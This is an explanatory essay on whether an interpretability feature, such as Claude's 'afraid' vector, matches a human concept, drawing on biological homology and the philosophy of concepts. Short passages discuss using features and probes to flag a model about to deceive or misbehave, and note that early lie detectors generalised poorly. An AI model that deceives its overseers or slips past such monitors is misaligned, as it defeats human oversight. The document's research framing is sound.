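# Whether a human-like feature inside an AI model is the same concept a person has

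## What it means to find a concept in a network

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside artificial neural networks, the systems of adjustable numbers behind modern AI, as they turn inputs into outputs. Researchers often report finding a familiar human idea inside a network. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) describes a pattern of activity inside Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that grows stronger on text about fear. It also grows stronger when a user writes that someone is breaking into their apartment and their phone is almost dead, even though the message never mentions fear. The pattern also makes the model more likely to produce words such as "panic" and "terror". The researchers call it the "afraid" vector and take it to encode the concept of fear.

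People also have a concept of fear, which raises the question of whether theirs is the same as the model's. This is about the concept of fear, not the feeling: a person can know what fear is while feeling calm, and Sofroniew and colleagues say that their results do not imply any subjective experience in the model. The question is hard to answer without knowing what the researchers found, what a concept does for a person, and what "same" means here.

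### From text to activations

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. Each list then passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude, each layer has an attention step that brings in information from other positions in the text, so "bank" can end up with different numbers near "river" than near "loan". A small network called the multilayer perceptron then reworks the numbers at each position separately. Each of its units, or neurons, takes a weighted sum of the incoming numbers and passes the result through a simple fixed function.

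Both steps add their results to the running list and leave what is already there in place. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this out as a sum:

activations at layer L = starting numbers + all attention outputs up to L + all perceptron outputs up to L

Activations are the numbers that the network's units take on while it processes an input. The model uses the last layer's activations to compute a score for every possible next token. Training sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the prediction error, so nobody decides in advance which activations will track fear, and researchers have to look for them.

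### Directions

Researchers can sometimes find a concept in a single neuron, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) gives the example of a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. Researchers therefore usually look for directions, which are particular combinations of activations.

Suppose a model had only three activations at each position (real models have thousands). A direction would then be an arrow in three-dimensional space, described by three numbers such as (0.6, 0.8, 0). Researchers measure how strongly a text activates that direction by multiplying each activation by the matching number and adding the results. They call this sum a projection. A sentence about a burglar might produce the activations (3, 4, 1), which give a projection of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 + 0 × 1 = 5. A sentence about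 a cup of tea might produce (4, −3, 2), which give 2.4 − 2.4 + 0 = 0. The first activation alone would be misleading, since it is higher for the tea sentence.

Researchers can also use the direction to change the activations, which is called steering. Adding twice the direction to the tea activations gives (5.2, −1.4, 2), with a projection of 2. Researchers can then check whether the model's writing turns fearful.

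A space with a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at exact right angles, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. According to the superposition hypothesis, models use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than they have dimensions, which would explain the neuron that responds to both cats and cars. Barez and colleagues do not treat this hypothesis as established. They also describe the idea that concepts correspond to directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. For example, researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but other structures that affect refusal may remain undiscovered.

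### How researchers find a feature

Sofroniew and colleagues found the "afraid" vector by subtraction. For each of 171 emotion words, they prompted the model to write twelve short stories on each of 100 topics, with a character who feels that emotion. They averaged the activations for each story from the fiftieth token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and then averaged over all the stories for one emotion. From this they subtracted the mean across emotions. In the three-number model, if the fear stories averaged (4, 5, 1) and the stories as a whole averaged (1, 1, 1), the difference would be (3, 4, 0), or (0.6, 0.8, 0) once scaled to length one. The result captures whatever sets the fear stories apart, including incidental features of how this model writes them. The researchers removed some of these features by taking out the directions that vary most in emotionally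 neutral text, though they think some probably survive.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a chosen property from activations. They label some texts as having the property and others as lacking it, and training finds a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum is high for the first group and low for the second. The weights form a direction. Räz explains an early version for image networks, the concept activation vector, which is the direction at right angles to the boundary that best separates pictures of, say, stripes from random pictures. An accurate probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but probing does not generally show whether the model uses it.

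Averages and probes both require someone to pick the property first. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second network that takes in the activations, re-expresses them as the strengths of a much longer list of features, and tries to rebuild the original numbers from those strengths. Its training minimises

(rebuilding error)² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

where λ is a constant that the researchers choose. The second term pushes most strengths to zero, so that a handful of features has to account for each input. Only afterwards does a person or an automated system look through the texts that activate a feature most and write a label for it.

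These results need careful interpretation. Barez and colleagues report that in a badly tuned sparse autoencoder, 10 to 50 percent of the features may almost never activate. Others duplicate one another, and a specific feature can take over cases that belong to a more general one, which then fails to activate when it should. The experimenters' settings also affect how finely the features divide things up. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers have no principled basis for preferring one division to another, and doubt that a single correct one exists.

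*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that researchers call features: single neurons, directions, the elements of a sparse autoencoder, and the nodes of a circuit (the connected parts of a network that compute something and use it). Williams and colleagues worry about a different problem, confusing a component of the network with the property of the world it stands for. Philosophers call the component the vehicle and the property the content. On a map of London, the ink is the vehicle and the city is the content. A feature is a pattern of activity inside a network, often a direction, that researchers treat as standing for one thing. This makes it a vehicle, and the label "afraid" is a hypothesis about its content.

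### What a concept does for a person

In psychology, a concept is a mental representation that a person uses to sort things, draw inferences and act. Interpretability researchers often use the word more loosely. Barez and colleagues use it for any distinct, reusable unit of information, including units that have no natural human description. Networks clearly have concepts in this loose sense, but that doesn't settle how similar any of them are to human concepts.

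The most familiar use of a concept is to sort things. In *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts*, Shani (2026) uses the zebra as an example. Someone who has the concept can recognise a zebra they have never seen before, tell zebras from horses, and learn that an okapi is not a zebra despite its stripes.

Concepts also let people apply what they know about one thing to another. Lake and Murphy (2020), in *Word meaning in minds and machines*, imagine a woman who tells a colleague that she cannot come to a reception because of Fred, and then explains that Fred is her dog. The colleague understands that somebody has to feed Fred and let him out, though she mentioned neither. People can combine concepts too, as in "apartment dog", which most listeners understand the first time they hear it. Concepts guide action as well. A person who hears "Watch out for the car" knows what to look for and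 why it is dangerous, and may jump back onto the sidewalk because cars almost always stay on the road.

Shani counts thirteen such operations and does not think the list is complete. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, uses only two roles: identifying what a concept applies to and making certain tasks possible. Both come in degrees. For example, a child may add positive numbers correctly but make mistakes when one is negative. Freiesleben derives two conditions from these roles for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must become active on instances of the concept, and removing or altering the part must remove or change the concept's role in the network's predictions.

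A feature that responds to frightening passages can distinguish them from other passages. People also use their concept of fear to infer that a frightened child will want to leave, to form combinations such as "stage fright", and to judge when to comfort someone. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) argues that describing a feature in human terms is not enough to show that a language model has a human concept, and that researchers must also show that the feature plays the same role in the model's computation as the concept does for people.

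### Two kinds of likeness in biology

Biologists distinguish two kinds of resemblance between species. Homology is the sameness of a structure in two lineages that inherited it from a common ancestor. The bones in a bat's wing and a human hand have the same arrangement for this reason, as NCSE's *What is Homology?* explains. Analogy, or convergence, is a resemblance that evolved separately in each lineage. Bird wings began as the forelimbs of dinosaurs and insect wings as gill-like appendages of ancient insects, and evolution shaped each separately for flight. Biologists have criteria for telling homology from analogy, but they first have to specify which aspect they are comparing. *Bringing Homologies Into Focus* (2008) illustrates this with the eye. The lens eyes of humans and squid evolved independently, but both lineages inherited Pax6, a gene that helps control eye development, from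 a common ancestor.

### Content, mechanism and origin

"Same" can mean several things. A bat's wing and a human arm share an origin but do different jobs, while bird and insect wings do the same job but evolved separately. Asking whether a feature in a network is the same concept a person has likewise combines three questions, and evidence that helps answer one may be useless for another.

A feature's content is what it stands for. A feature that seems to represent fear may stand for the same thing as people's concept of fear, or only for something that tends to accompany fear, such as danger or the vocabulary of thrillers. Examples alone may not decide which. Räz notes that where people see a plane in a picture, an image network may be responding to "a shiny tube with horizontal bars", and both descriptions fit the same photographs. Philosophers disagree about what determines the content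 of a representation, and therefore about how much has to match before two concepts count as one.

A mechanism is how a system does something, including which parts are involved, how they connect, and what each contributes. An electronic calculator and a person with a pencil can both add 48 and 57, but the steps they take have little in common. Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that the model's emotion concepts share a mechanism with the emotional circuitry of the human brain, and they say the mechanisms may be quite different. They also found no evidence that the Claude character has an emotional state that persists in the network's activity.

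A likeness between a model's feature and a human concept can have more than one origin. A language model learns from an enormous body of text that people wrote, and *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's shorter account for general readers, describes the emotion vectors as largely inherited from that text. A likeness might also arise because two systems faced the same task and arrived at the same solution, as birds and insects did with wings.

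### Why the answer matters

Developers would like to use features as early warnings that a model is about to misbehave. Anthropic suggests tracking the vectors for desperation or panic during training or use, and other researchers are testing probes for deception. Anyone who relies on a feature labeled "deception" assumes that it covers what people mean by deception, even in situations the researchers didn't test.

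The ordinary concept of deception is fairly intricate. On the standard philosophical account, which Williams and colleagues set out, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to form a false belief. To lie is to assert something one does not believe. An athlete can deceive an opponent with a feint, without speaking, and a novelist can write many false statements without deceiving anyone. A probe trained on true and false statements could therefore classify similar statements almost perfectly, yet flag fiction and honest mistakes and miss a report that misleads by omission.

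Whether a feature in a network matches a human concept is mainly a question of content, but mechanism and origin also matter. Even if the two agree on every case tested, the agreement is more likely to last if similar processes produce it. Agreement that depends only on a cue shared by the test cases will fail when that cue is absent.

Early lie detectors had this problem. In 2023 two research groups reported that they could tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true or false, one of them in a paper titled "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying". The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then showed that these detectors generalised poorly. They also argued that a state carrying such information is a belief only if the system uses that information. In response, other researchers built new datasets and began to test the directions they found in the activations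 by intervening on them.

Sofroniew and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with one of their own probes, which they had trained to detect a character's emotion from dialogue, whether or not the character expressed it. On held-out dialogues, the probe identified hidden emotions correctly 76 percent of the time, compared with about 7 percent for guessing among the fifteen options. But when they ran it over a large collection of ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content. The researchers suspect that it had learned quirks of the training dialogues. The test score did not reveal this problem. Barez and colleagues therefore advise that when a probe signals deception, researchers should intervene on the model to check whether the signal is a false alarm.

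## How biologists tell inheritance from convergence

In 1843, the English anatomist Richard Owen defined a homolog as "the same organ in different animals", however much its form and function varied. Moles dig with their forelimbs and bats fly with theirs, but by Owen's definition these are the same organ. His definition did not mention ancestry. In *On the hodological criterion for homology*, Faunes, Botelho and colleagues (2015) explain that anatomists of the time attributed this sameness to a shared plan, much as they explained similar structures in minerals. After Darwin, biologists replaced the plan with a common ancestor and redefined a homolog as the same trait in different lineages that inherited it from that ancestor.

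This gave biologists a new explanation for sameness, but they still identified it by comparing the bodies and embryos of available animals, because nobody can examine an ancestor's soft tissues after 300 million years. They use several criteria.

### The criteria

The oldest criterion is relative position. About thirty years before Owen, the French anatomist Étienne Geoffroy Saint-Hilaire proposed that corresponding parts keep the same connections to the parts around them, even when their shape changes. An elephant's trunk and a whale's blowhole are both noses. Puelles and Garcia-Calero (2026) use them in *Field Homology in the Brain of Vertebrates* to show how easily form and function change while the organ stays the same.

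Biologists also compare structural details, especially those that the organ's function does not require. Every wing has to be broad and light, so these traits are weak evidence of common ancestry. Bats and birds also share an arrangement of one bone in the upper arm and two in the forearm, which is stronger evidence because flight does not require it.

Two structures that look nothing alike may still be linked by intermediate forms. Two of the bones in the human middle ear correspond to bones that form the jaw joint in reptiles. Fossils of early relatives of mammals show these bones shrinking step by step, and a few species had the old jaw joint and the new one side by side. Brains rarely fossilise, so anyone comparing them has to look for intermediates among living species.

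Embryologists favor developmental origin as the criterion. In a mammal embryo, one of those ear bones begins as the end of the cartilage along the lower jaw, which supports the fossil evidence. But as early as 1894, the embryologist Edmund Wilson objected that homologous structures can develop in different ways.

In recent decades, biologists have also compared gene expression, meaning which genes are active in which cells, and when. This evidence revived Geoffroy's idea that a lobster has the body plan of a vertebrate turned upside down, though most historians think he lost that argument at the time. In the 1990s, molecular biologists found that related genes determine back and belly in fly and frog embryos, with the pattern inverted.

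Similar gene expression can also mislead. Acorn worms have no brain, yet the genes that mark out a vertebrate's forebrain, midbrain and hindbrain are active in the worm's outer tissue in almost exactly the same front-to-back order (Hejnol and Lowe, 2015, *Embracing the comparative approach*). It is also unclear how many genes have to match. One team argued for homology between nervous systems after finding that at least 14 of 22 genes had comparable patterns. Sanetra, Begemann and colleagues (2005), in *Conservation and co-option in developmental programmes*, ask whether 10 of the 22 would have been enough.

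For parts of a nervous system, biologists can also compare connectivity, meaning where a group of neurons gets its signals and where it sends them. Anatomists call the study of these pathways hodology.

### Why no single criterion is enough

These criteria often disagree. In 1971 the embryologist Gavin de Beer published a paper titled "Homology: an unsolved problem", and Faunes and colleagues quote its four main conclusions.

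De Beer concluded that homologous structures need not grow from matching parts of the egg or embryo. For example, a newt that loses the lens of an eye grows a new one from the iris, although the original lens grew from the skin of the embryo's head. He also concluded that homologous structures can start forming in response to different signals from neighboring tissue.

The other two concern genes. The same genes can control structures that are not homologous. Sanetra and colleagues give the example of the gene *distal-less*, which is active in the limbs of vertebrates and in the tube feet of starfish and their relatives, though the two did not descend from the same organ in a common ancestor. Conversely, different genes can control homologous structures. Spiders need the genes *notch* and *delta* to divide their bodies into segments, but fruit flies do not.

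So a mismatch in development does not refute homology, and a match in genes does not establish it.

### Likeness first, then the family tree

Hejnol and Lowe describe a two-step test. If two traits are similar enough by the criteria above (position, structure, development or gene expression), biologists first hypothesize that they are homologous. They then test that hypothesis by placing the trait on a family tree of the species and asking whether a single origin is the simplest explanation for which species have it. They usually judge simplicity by parsimony, meaning the fewest evolutionary changes.

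Biologists can test whether bats and birds inherited their wings from a common ancestor by comparing them with mice, kangaroos, crocodiles and lizards. Among these six groups, bats are most closely related to mice, then kangaroos, and birds are most closely related to crocodiles, then lizards. If wings evolved separately in bats and birds, the tree needs two changes. If the common ancestor of all six groups had wings, the tree needs five, because wings evolved once and were then lost in mice, kangaroos, crocodiles and lizards. Separate origins are the better explanation because they require fewer changes. However, all six groups have ancestors with forelimbs, so a single origin is enough to explain the forelimbs. Bat and bird wings are therefore homologous as forelimbs but convergent as wings.

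Whether biologists think bats and birds inherited their wings from a common ancestor depends on how the animals are related, as well as on the wings themselves. Hejnol and Lowe repeat the biologist Mário de Pinna's question of what would happen if bats turned out to be the closest relatives of birds. Biologists would probably conclude that the two had inherited their wings from a winged ancestor, even with no new evidence about the wings.

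The test can count against inheritance even when two features are strikingly similar. Insects and vertebrates both have three-part brains, with related genes active in a similar order along them. Some biologists inferred that their common ancestor, a small animal that lived more than 500 million years ago, already had a three-part brain. Hejnol and Lowe looked at the other animals on the insects' side of the tree. The earliest branches of that group include several kinds of marine worm that, like roundworms, have a simple, undivided ring of nerve tissue around the gut. Velvet worms, which are close relatives of insects and spiders, seem to have a two-part brain. If the three-part brain were ancestral, the line leading to insects would have had to keep it for millions of years while all these side branches lost every trace of it. Hejnol and Lowe conclude that it probably evolved separately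 in insects and vertebrates, though anatomists still disagree about some of the animals involved.

Biologists have to build the evolutionary tree from evidence other than the trait they are comparing. If they grouped animals by their brains and then used the grouping to decide which brains are homologous, their reasoning would be circular. DNA sequences have largely solved this problem, because biologists can compare them without looking at anatomy.

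### The forebrains of birds and mammals

One dispute over the brain has involved nearly all of these criteria. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived about 320 million years ago. In mammals, most of the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, is neocortex, a sheet of neurons in six layers. In birds, the neurons of the pallium instead form clusters, many of them in a region called the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR). Yet some birds solve problems about as well as apes do.

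In the late 1960s the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten began to trace the wiring of the bird forebrain and found a circuit like one in mammals. In a mammal, signals from the senses pass through the thalamus to neurons in layer 4 of the neocortex. Those neurons pass them on to layers 2 and 3, which combine information, and layers 5 and 6 send the results to other parts of the brain. The bird's dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR) has the same three stages, but each is a cluster of neurons instead of a layer. Karten proposed that the clusters and the layers are homologous, which would mean that the common ancestor of birds and mammals already had the circuit.

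Luis Puelles and colleagues studied embryos instead, using the genes active in the early brain to map the territories from which its parts grow. The neocortex grows from the upper territory of the embryonic pallium and the DVR from a lower one. In mammals, this lower territory mostly produces part of the amygdala and a region of cortex that handles smell. This evidence suggests that the DVR's counterpart is the amygdala or something near it, and that the matching circuits in the neocortex and DVR evolved separately. The two camps kept using their own methods for decades, and the neuroscientist Maria Antonietta Tosches said in Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) that they were "giving completely different answers to this big question".

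More data on gene expression did not settle the question, because the result depended on which genes researchers compared. Some found that genes typical of particular neocortical layers were active in the clusters of the DVR, which supported Karten's view. Zaremba (2025), in *Development and Evolution of Pallial Cell Types and Structures in Amniotes*, reviews studies that measured the activity of thousands of genes in single cells. The DVR neurons of birds and reptiles looked most like neocortex when researchers compared all active genes, but more like the amygdala and the smell cortex when they compared only transcription factors, the genes that switch other genes on and off. One explanation is that transcription factors preserve a cell type's identity over long periods, while many other genes reflect the cell's function, and cells with similar functions can come to resemble each other.

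### When and where the neurons form

Two papers published in *Science* in 2025 tried to combine the approaches. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues compared chicks, geckos and mice. They injected embryos at early, middle and late stages with a substance that cells build into their DNA when they divide. The substance marks neurons that form around the time of the injection, so the researchers could work out the order in which the circuit's stations appear.

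In the chick's DVR, the neurons that receive signals from the thalamus form first, but in the mouse neocortex, several other kinds of neuron form before them, and the neurons that combine information form last. Birds have a second sensory region, the hyperpallium, which, unlike the DVR, grows from the same embryonic territory as the neocortex. The researchers found no link there between when a neuron forms and which station it joins. Geckos had both patterns, with a mouse-like order in the upper part of the pallium and a chick-like order in the DVR. The gecko result comes from eight embryos, too few for statistical tests.

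They then measured gene activity in early-forming neurons, 3,123 from chicks and 3,634 from mice, and used an algorithm to group similar cells across the pooled sets. Excitatory neurons, which activate other neurons and make up the three stations, formed six groups, four of them almost entirely from one species. None of the four groups of inhibitory neurons, which quieten other neurons, came mainly from one species. The researchers conclude that birds and mammals inherited the inhibitory cells but evolved the circuit separately.

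This conclusion rests on the researchers' stated assumption that homologous circuits develop in equivalent ways, which De Beer's first two conclusions contradict. In the researchers' defense, they found a tightly conserved order of development when they applied the same method to the cerebellum, which biologists already regarded as homologous across these animals. They concede that their method cannot definitively rule out homology, because natural selection might have preserved an ancient circuit while the way it develops changed. Against this possibility, they point out that nobody has found the circuit in amphibians. But amphibians would also lack a circuit that first appeared in the common ancestor of mammals, birds and reptiles, so its absence there does little to distinguish homology from convergence.

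Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues, a team that included some of the same people, wrote the other paper, *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*. They also found that birds share most types of inhibitory neuron with mammals and reptiles. Zaremba's dissertation, which gives a fuller account of the work, catalogs the cell types of the whole chicken pallium in adults and embryos, maps where each type is found, and compares them with cells from mice, lizards and turtles.

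Some excitatory cells do seem to be shared. Those in the hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation, match across all these animals. Birds also have close counterparts of the main cell type in the claustrum, a thin structure beneath the mammalian cortex, and cells that resemble those in the deepest layers of the neocortex. Most of the matches that Karten's theory predicts did not appear. The bird neurons that combine information resemble deep-layer cells rather than those of layers 2 and 3, which may exist only in mammals. Puelles's map fits better, but some of the matching cell types sit in territories that the map labels as different.

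Zaremba also found convergence inside a single brain. In adult chickens, neurons in the hyperpallium closely resemble neurons in part of the DVR. The two populations come from separate lineages and look quite different in the embryo. They become alike only late in development, perhaps as sensory input increases. If cells in the same animal can become alike because they do similar work, a resemblance between the adult cells of two species is weak evidence that both inherited them from a common ancestor.

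The dispute is easier to understand once the trait is specified. Marco Grillo, a co-author of the study of chicks, geckos and mice, compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats in Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025). The comparison fits well because birds and mammals inherited a pallium, as they inherited forelimbs, but on present evidence they probably evolved their sensory circuits separately.

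### Wiring or embryonic territory

Not everyone accepts embryos and genes as the deciding evidence. Faunes and colleagues argued in 2015 that biologists should compare a structure at the level at which they define it. A neocortex is a large collection of neurons defined by its relations with the senses, the muscles and the rest of the brain. The DVR's wiring resembles that of the neocortex, whatever genes are active in it. They therefore want biologists to give priority to connectivity when comparing structures of this size, and to use genes and cell types for questions about genes and cell types.

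This is a good argument against treating a match between genes as a match between organs, but it is weaker evidence that the circuit was inherited. Circuits that do the same job may end up with the same wiring because few arrangements work well, which is how Rueda-Alaña and colleagues explain the likeness. Studies of connections have not always matched the DVR with the neocortex, either. One of the first proposals to match it with the amygdala came from a study of connections in reptiles. Faunes and colleagues also use "homology" more broadly than most biologists. They treat whether the common ancestor had the trait as relevant to explaining a homology but not to defining one, so two circuits could count as homologous even if they evolved in parallel.

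Puelles and Garcia-Calero take the opposite side in their 2026 paper, defending field homology, which compares whole territories that grow from the same region of the embryo. Suppose one such territory produces three more neuron clusters in mammals than in birds. The clusters cannot all be paired off, but the territories still correspond as wholes because they occupy the same place in the plan of the brain and the same developmental genes build them. Puelles and Garcia-Calero report that this approach led to the discovery of the claustrum in birds. The bird claustrum lies near the surface of the brain instead of deep inside it, so biologists looking for something that resembled a mammal's claustrum would have missed it.

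Critics find the idea too vague, and Puelles and Garcia-Calero acknowledge the worry that it could be used to call almost any structures homologous. The idea also requires an agreed map of the territories, which does not yet exist. Zaremba's matches across territories suggest that the boundaries may differ between birds and mammals. Puelles and Garcia-Calero rely on embryos partly because they think the test of ancestry cannot be applied directly to brains, which leave no fossils. They accept, however, that comparing living species can show roughly when a structure arose.

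### What the *Pax6* experiments add

Besides observing animals as they are, biologists can interfere with their development. The best-known case concerns *Pax6*, the gene involved in the separately evolved eyes of humans and squid. In 1995 Walter Gehring's laboratory in Basel switched on the fruit fly's version of the gene in parts of the larva that normally become wings, legs and antennae, and the flies grew extra eyes there. The mouse's version also produced extra eyes, and these were fly eyes, with many small facets.

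Observation had shown only that *Pax6* is active where eyes form. The experiment showed that it can trigger the growth of an eye, and that the mouse and fly versions are still similar enough to substitute for each other after more than 500 million years of separate evolution. Biologists call this deep homology, meaning that animals inherited the genetic machinery from a common ancestor, but the organs it helps build may have separate origins.

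The experiment cannot show that the eyes themselves are homologous. The mouse gene triggered eye development, but everything that made the result a fly's eye was already in the fly. To find out whether the common ancestor had eyes, biologists have to return to the family tree, where animals with image-forming eyes are scattered among lineages without them. Sanetra and colleagues infer from this that such eyes evolved several times. Some researchers think that *Pax6* gained its role separately in each new kind of eye, rather than being a master control for eyes all along. The answer may also differ between parts of the eye, since vertebrate and invertebrate eyes seem to contain some inherited types of light-sensitive cell alongside cells with no common origin.

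Gene swaps between species have the same limitation in studies of the brain. Fruit flies without a working copy of the brain-building gene *emx* develop abnormally. The roundworm's version of the gene partly repairs the damage, even though roundworms do not have a three-part brain. Hejnol and Lowe conclude that these experiments show how genes interact within a network but provide little evidence about ancestors' anatomy.

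### What carries over to artificial networks

Researchers can apply much of the first step to a feature in a language model, comparing it with a human concept by what activates it, how it relates to other features, what it connects to and what happens when they disturb it. They need to say which trait they are comparing, as with forelimbs and wings. They also need to check whether the match holds when they change what they measure, because the match between the DVR in the bird forebrain and the neocortex did not.

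Relative position is harder to apply. An elephant's nose and a whale's nose occupy the same place in a shared body plan, but a brain and a transformer have no common plan, so there is no agreed way to match the position of layer 20 in a model to a region of the cortex. Development is easier to study in networks than in animals because engineers can save copies of a model throughout its training and examine each one. However, these copies are intermediate forms between an untrained network and a trained one, not between a network and a person.

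The second step has no equivalent for comparing people with AI models, because it counts gains and losses along the branches of a family tree, and no tree connects brains with artificial networks. AI models have lineages, because developers often build one model from another, but those lineages don't include people. Some philosophers have tried to extend homology to cognition, which may loosen the requirement of biological descent. Without a tree, a similarity between a feature and a concept remains a hypothesis with several possible explanations, as the similarity between bat and bird wings was after the first step.

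A language model learns from text written by people who already had the concept of fear, so researchers cannot simply call the likeness convergence either. In the standard example of convergence, bats and birds evolved wings without copying each other. The biologists' test was not designed to detect inheritance through text.

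## What would make two concepts the same

Biologists must specify a trait before they can say whether bat and bird wings are the same, and anyone comparing two concepts must also specify what is being compared. Philosophers have proposed several standards for calling two concepts the same, and the choice of standard affects how researchers interpret their results. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) argue that researchers' assumptions about meaning and representation, often unstated, determine which evidence about a model they treat as relevant. A researcher who thinks a concept depends on what it applies to will care most about which texts activate a feature, while one who thinks it depends on inference will want to know what the feature leads the model to do next.

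### Picking out the same things

On the simplest view, two concepts are the same if they apply to the same things. A French speaker's concept of a *chat* is the same as an English speaker's concept of a cat because both apply to cats and to nothing else. Some who hold this view think that causes connect a concept to the things it applies to, so the concept of a cat applies to cats because cats cause people to say "cat".

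If a concept's identity depends only on the stuff it refers to, we can explain how people share a concept even when some of them know little about that stuff. *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (Fodor and Lepore, 1999) uses the example of Homer, who presumably knew that water is wet and drinkable and that it freezes in winter, but knew no chemistry. On this view, Homer and a modern chemist have the same concept of water but know different things about it.

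The view that two concepts are the same if they apply to the same things has trouble with cases in which someone can think of one thing in two ways. *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role* traces the basic objection to the logician Gottlob Frege. The morning star and the evening star are both the planet Venus, but someone who does not know this can believe that the morning star is a planet and doubt that the evening star is. The two concepts seem different even though they apply to the same object. Features raise a similar difficulty, as in Räz's example of the plane and the shiny tube.

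### Playing the same role in inference

Frege's case suggests that what people infer also matters. On this second view, what makes a concept the one it is is its inferential role, meaning the beliefs that lead a person to apply it and the conclusions and actions that follow. Someone who wants to see the evening star goes outside at dusk, while someone who wants to see the morning star gets up before dawn. Both are looking for Venus, but they act differently because the two concepts have different inferential roles.

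But no two people make all the same inferences. In an example from Fodor and Lepore, one person thinks that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and another has never heard of Guadalajara. If every inference helps determine which concept a person has, these two have different concepts of Nebraska. Nor would any two people share a concept of fear, since everyone has some beliefs about fear that others lack. Philosophers call this consequence holism, because the content of each thought then depends on all the others. Fodor and Lepore regard it as intolerable because, they argue, communication, language learning and scientific progress would be impossible if people never shared concepts.

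Two concepts could count as the same if they share the inferences that define them, such as the step from "bachelor" to "unmarried", even if the ordinary beliefs attached to them differ, such as that bachelors eat badly. This test requires a principle that separates definitions from beliefs. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether there is one, and Fodor and Lepore think there isn't.

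### Holding the same place among similarities

Another approach is to require only that the two concepts be similar. The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that concepts are positions in a space where nearby points stand for similar things. In a space of faces, for example, each face is a point, and one axis might measure the width of the nose. Churchland drew such a space with three axes, though he thought people's real one probably has at least twenty. In a neural network, the space has one axis for each unit, and an input's position is the pattern of activations it produces.

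Some evidence supports this idea. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, point out that people largely agree about which things are similar, and that they recognise a word faster after a related one. NETtalk, an early neural network, learned to pronounce written English. When its developers grouped its activations by closeness, the hard "c" fell next to "k", and vowels separated from consonants, much as people hear them.

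Two concepts can lie close together in a similarity space and still differ in a way that matters. Manufacturers make imitation diamonds as similar to real ones as they can, but a person who wants a diamond does not want an imitation. A landscape with a tiger in it may look much like the same landscape without one. Fodor and Lepore use these cases to argue that similarity is always similarity in some respect, and that the choice of axes determines which respects count. For example, if a space for comparing faces had an axis for the person's weight instead of the width of the nose, closeness would no longer predict which faces look alike.

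### Comparing spaces that share no axes

The choice of axes became the center of a long dispute. In their 1992 book *Holism*, Fodor and Lepore argued that two concepts can occupy similar positions only in the same space, and that two spaces are the same only if their axes stand for the same properties. To compare your concept of a face with mine, we must first establish that your axis for nose width stands for the same property as mine. This requires deciding whether two concepts are identical, which the appeal to similarity was supposed to make unnecessary.

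A position in a network with three units is a list of three numbers, which has no counterpart in a network with five units. Even if both networks have three units, nothing pairs the first unit of one with the first unit of the other.

Laakso and Cottrell responded by ignoring the axes and comparing distances between items. Suppose one network has two units and places red at (0, 0), purple at (0, 1) and green at (3, 4). Another has three units and places the same colors at (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 3) and (1, 7, 9). We can compare the distances even though the positions are not comparable. In the first network, red is 1 from purple and 5 from green, and purple is about 4.2 from green. In the second, the distances are 2, 10 and about 8.5, exactly twice as large. The two lists of distances correlate perfectly, so by this measure both networks arrange the colors in the same way. Neuroscientists now use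 the same principle to compare brains and models, in a method called representational similarity analysis.

To test the idea, Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort 627 color samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They gave the samples to the networks in four formats, which were like the sense organs of different species. Three formats used measurements of each sample's light at different wavelengths. One wrote the measurements as decimals, another wrote them as binary digits, and a third spread each measurement over five input units. The fourth format gave only the sample's number in a list sorted by color.

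They trained five networks on each format, all with three hidden units (the units between input and output). For each network, they measured the distance between the hidden activations for every pair of samples, then correlated these distances across networks. The correlations were above 0.87 between networks trained on the same format, and still above 0.8 across the three formats based on measurements.

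A second experiment used networks with one to ten hidden units. Networks with one or two units failed to learn the task. Those with three to ten units arranged the samples in nearly the same way, with an average correlation of 0.934 among networks trained on the decimal format. The distances between hidden activations in these networks correlated only weakly with the distances between inputs, at 0.232 on average, so the networks had not simply copied the layout of their inputs.

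This answers the objection that networks with different numbers of units cannot be compared. The agreement between "species" is less impressive, because the decimal and spread-out formats were almost perfectly correlated before any training, and the binary format had a correlation of about 0.6 with both. Only the list numbers were very different, and networks trained on them matched the others less well. In the second experiment, their correlation with the decimal networks was only about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell attribute to shorter training. Still, both groups had learned to sort the colors, so two systems can agree on the sorting without arranging the items alike internally.

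### What remained of the objection

Churchland called this work "a decisive answer" to the challenge. He also revised his theory so that a point's content depended on both its position relative to other points and its causal relations to things in the environment.

Fodor and Lepore replied in 1999 that Paul Churchland had confused two kinds of space. The axes of a neural space are neurons, while the axes of a semantic space are properties such as hardness or weight. They argued that matching brain states across different numbers of neurons is therefore not enough to match meanings. It is like explaining how a vacuum tube and a transistor can both be amplifiers, which has nothing in particular to do with meaning.

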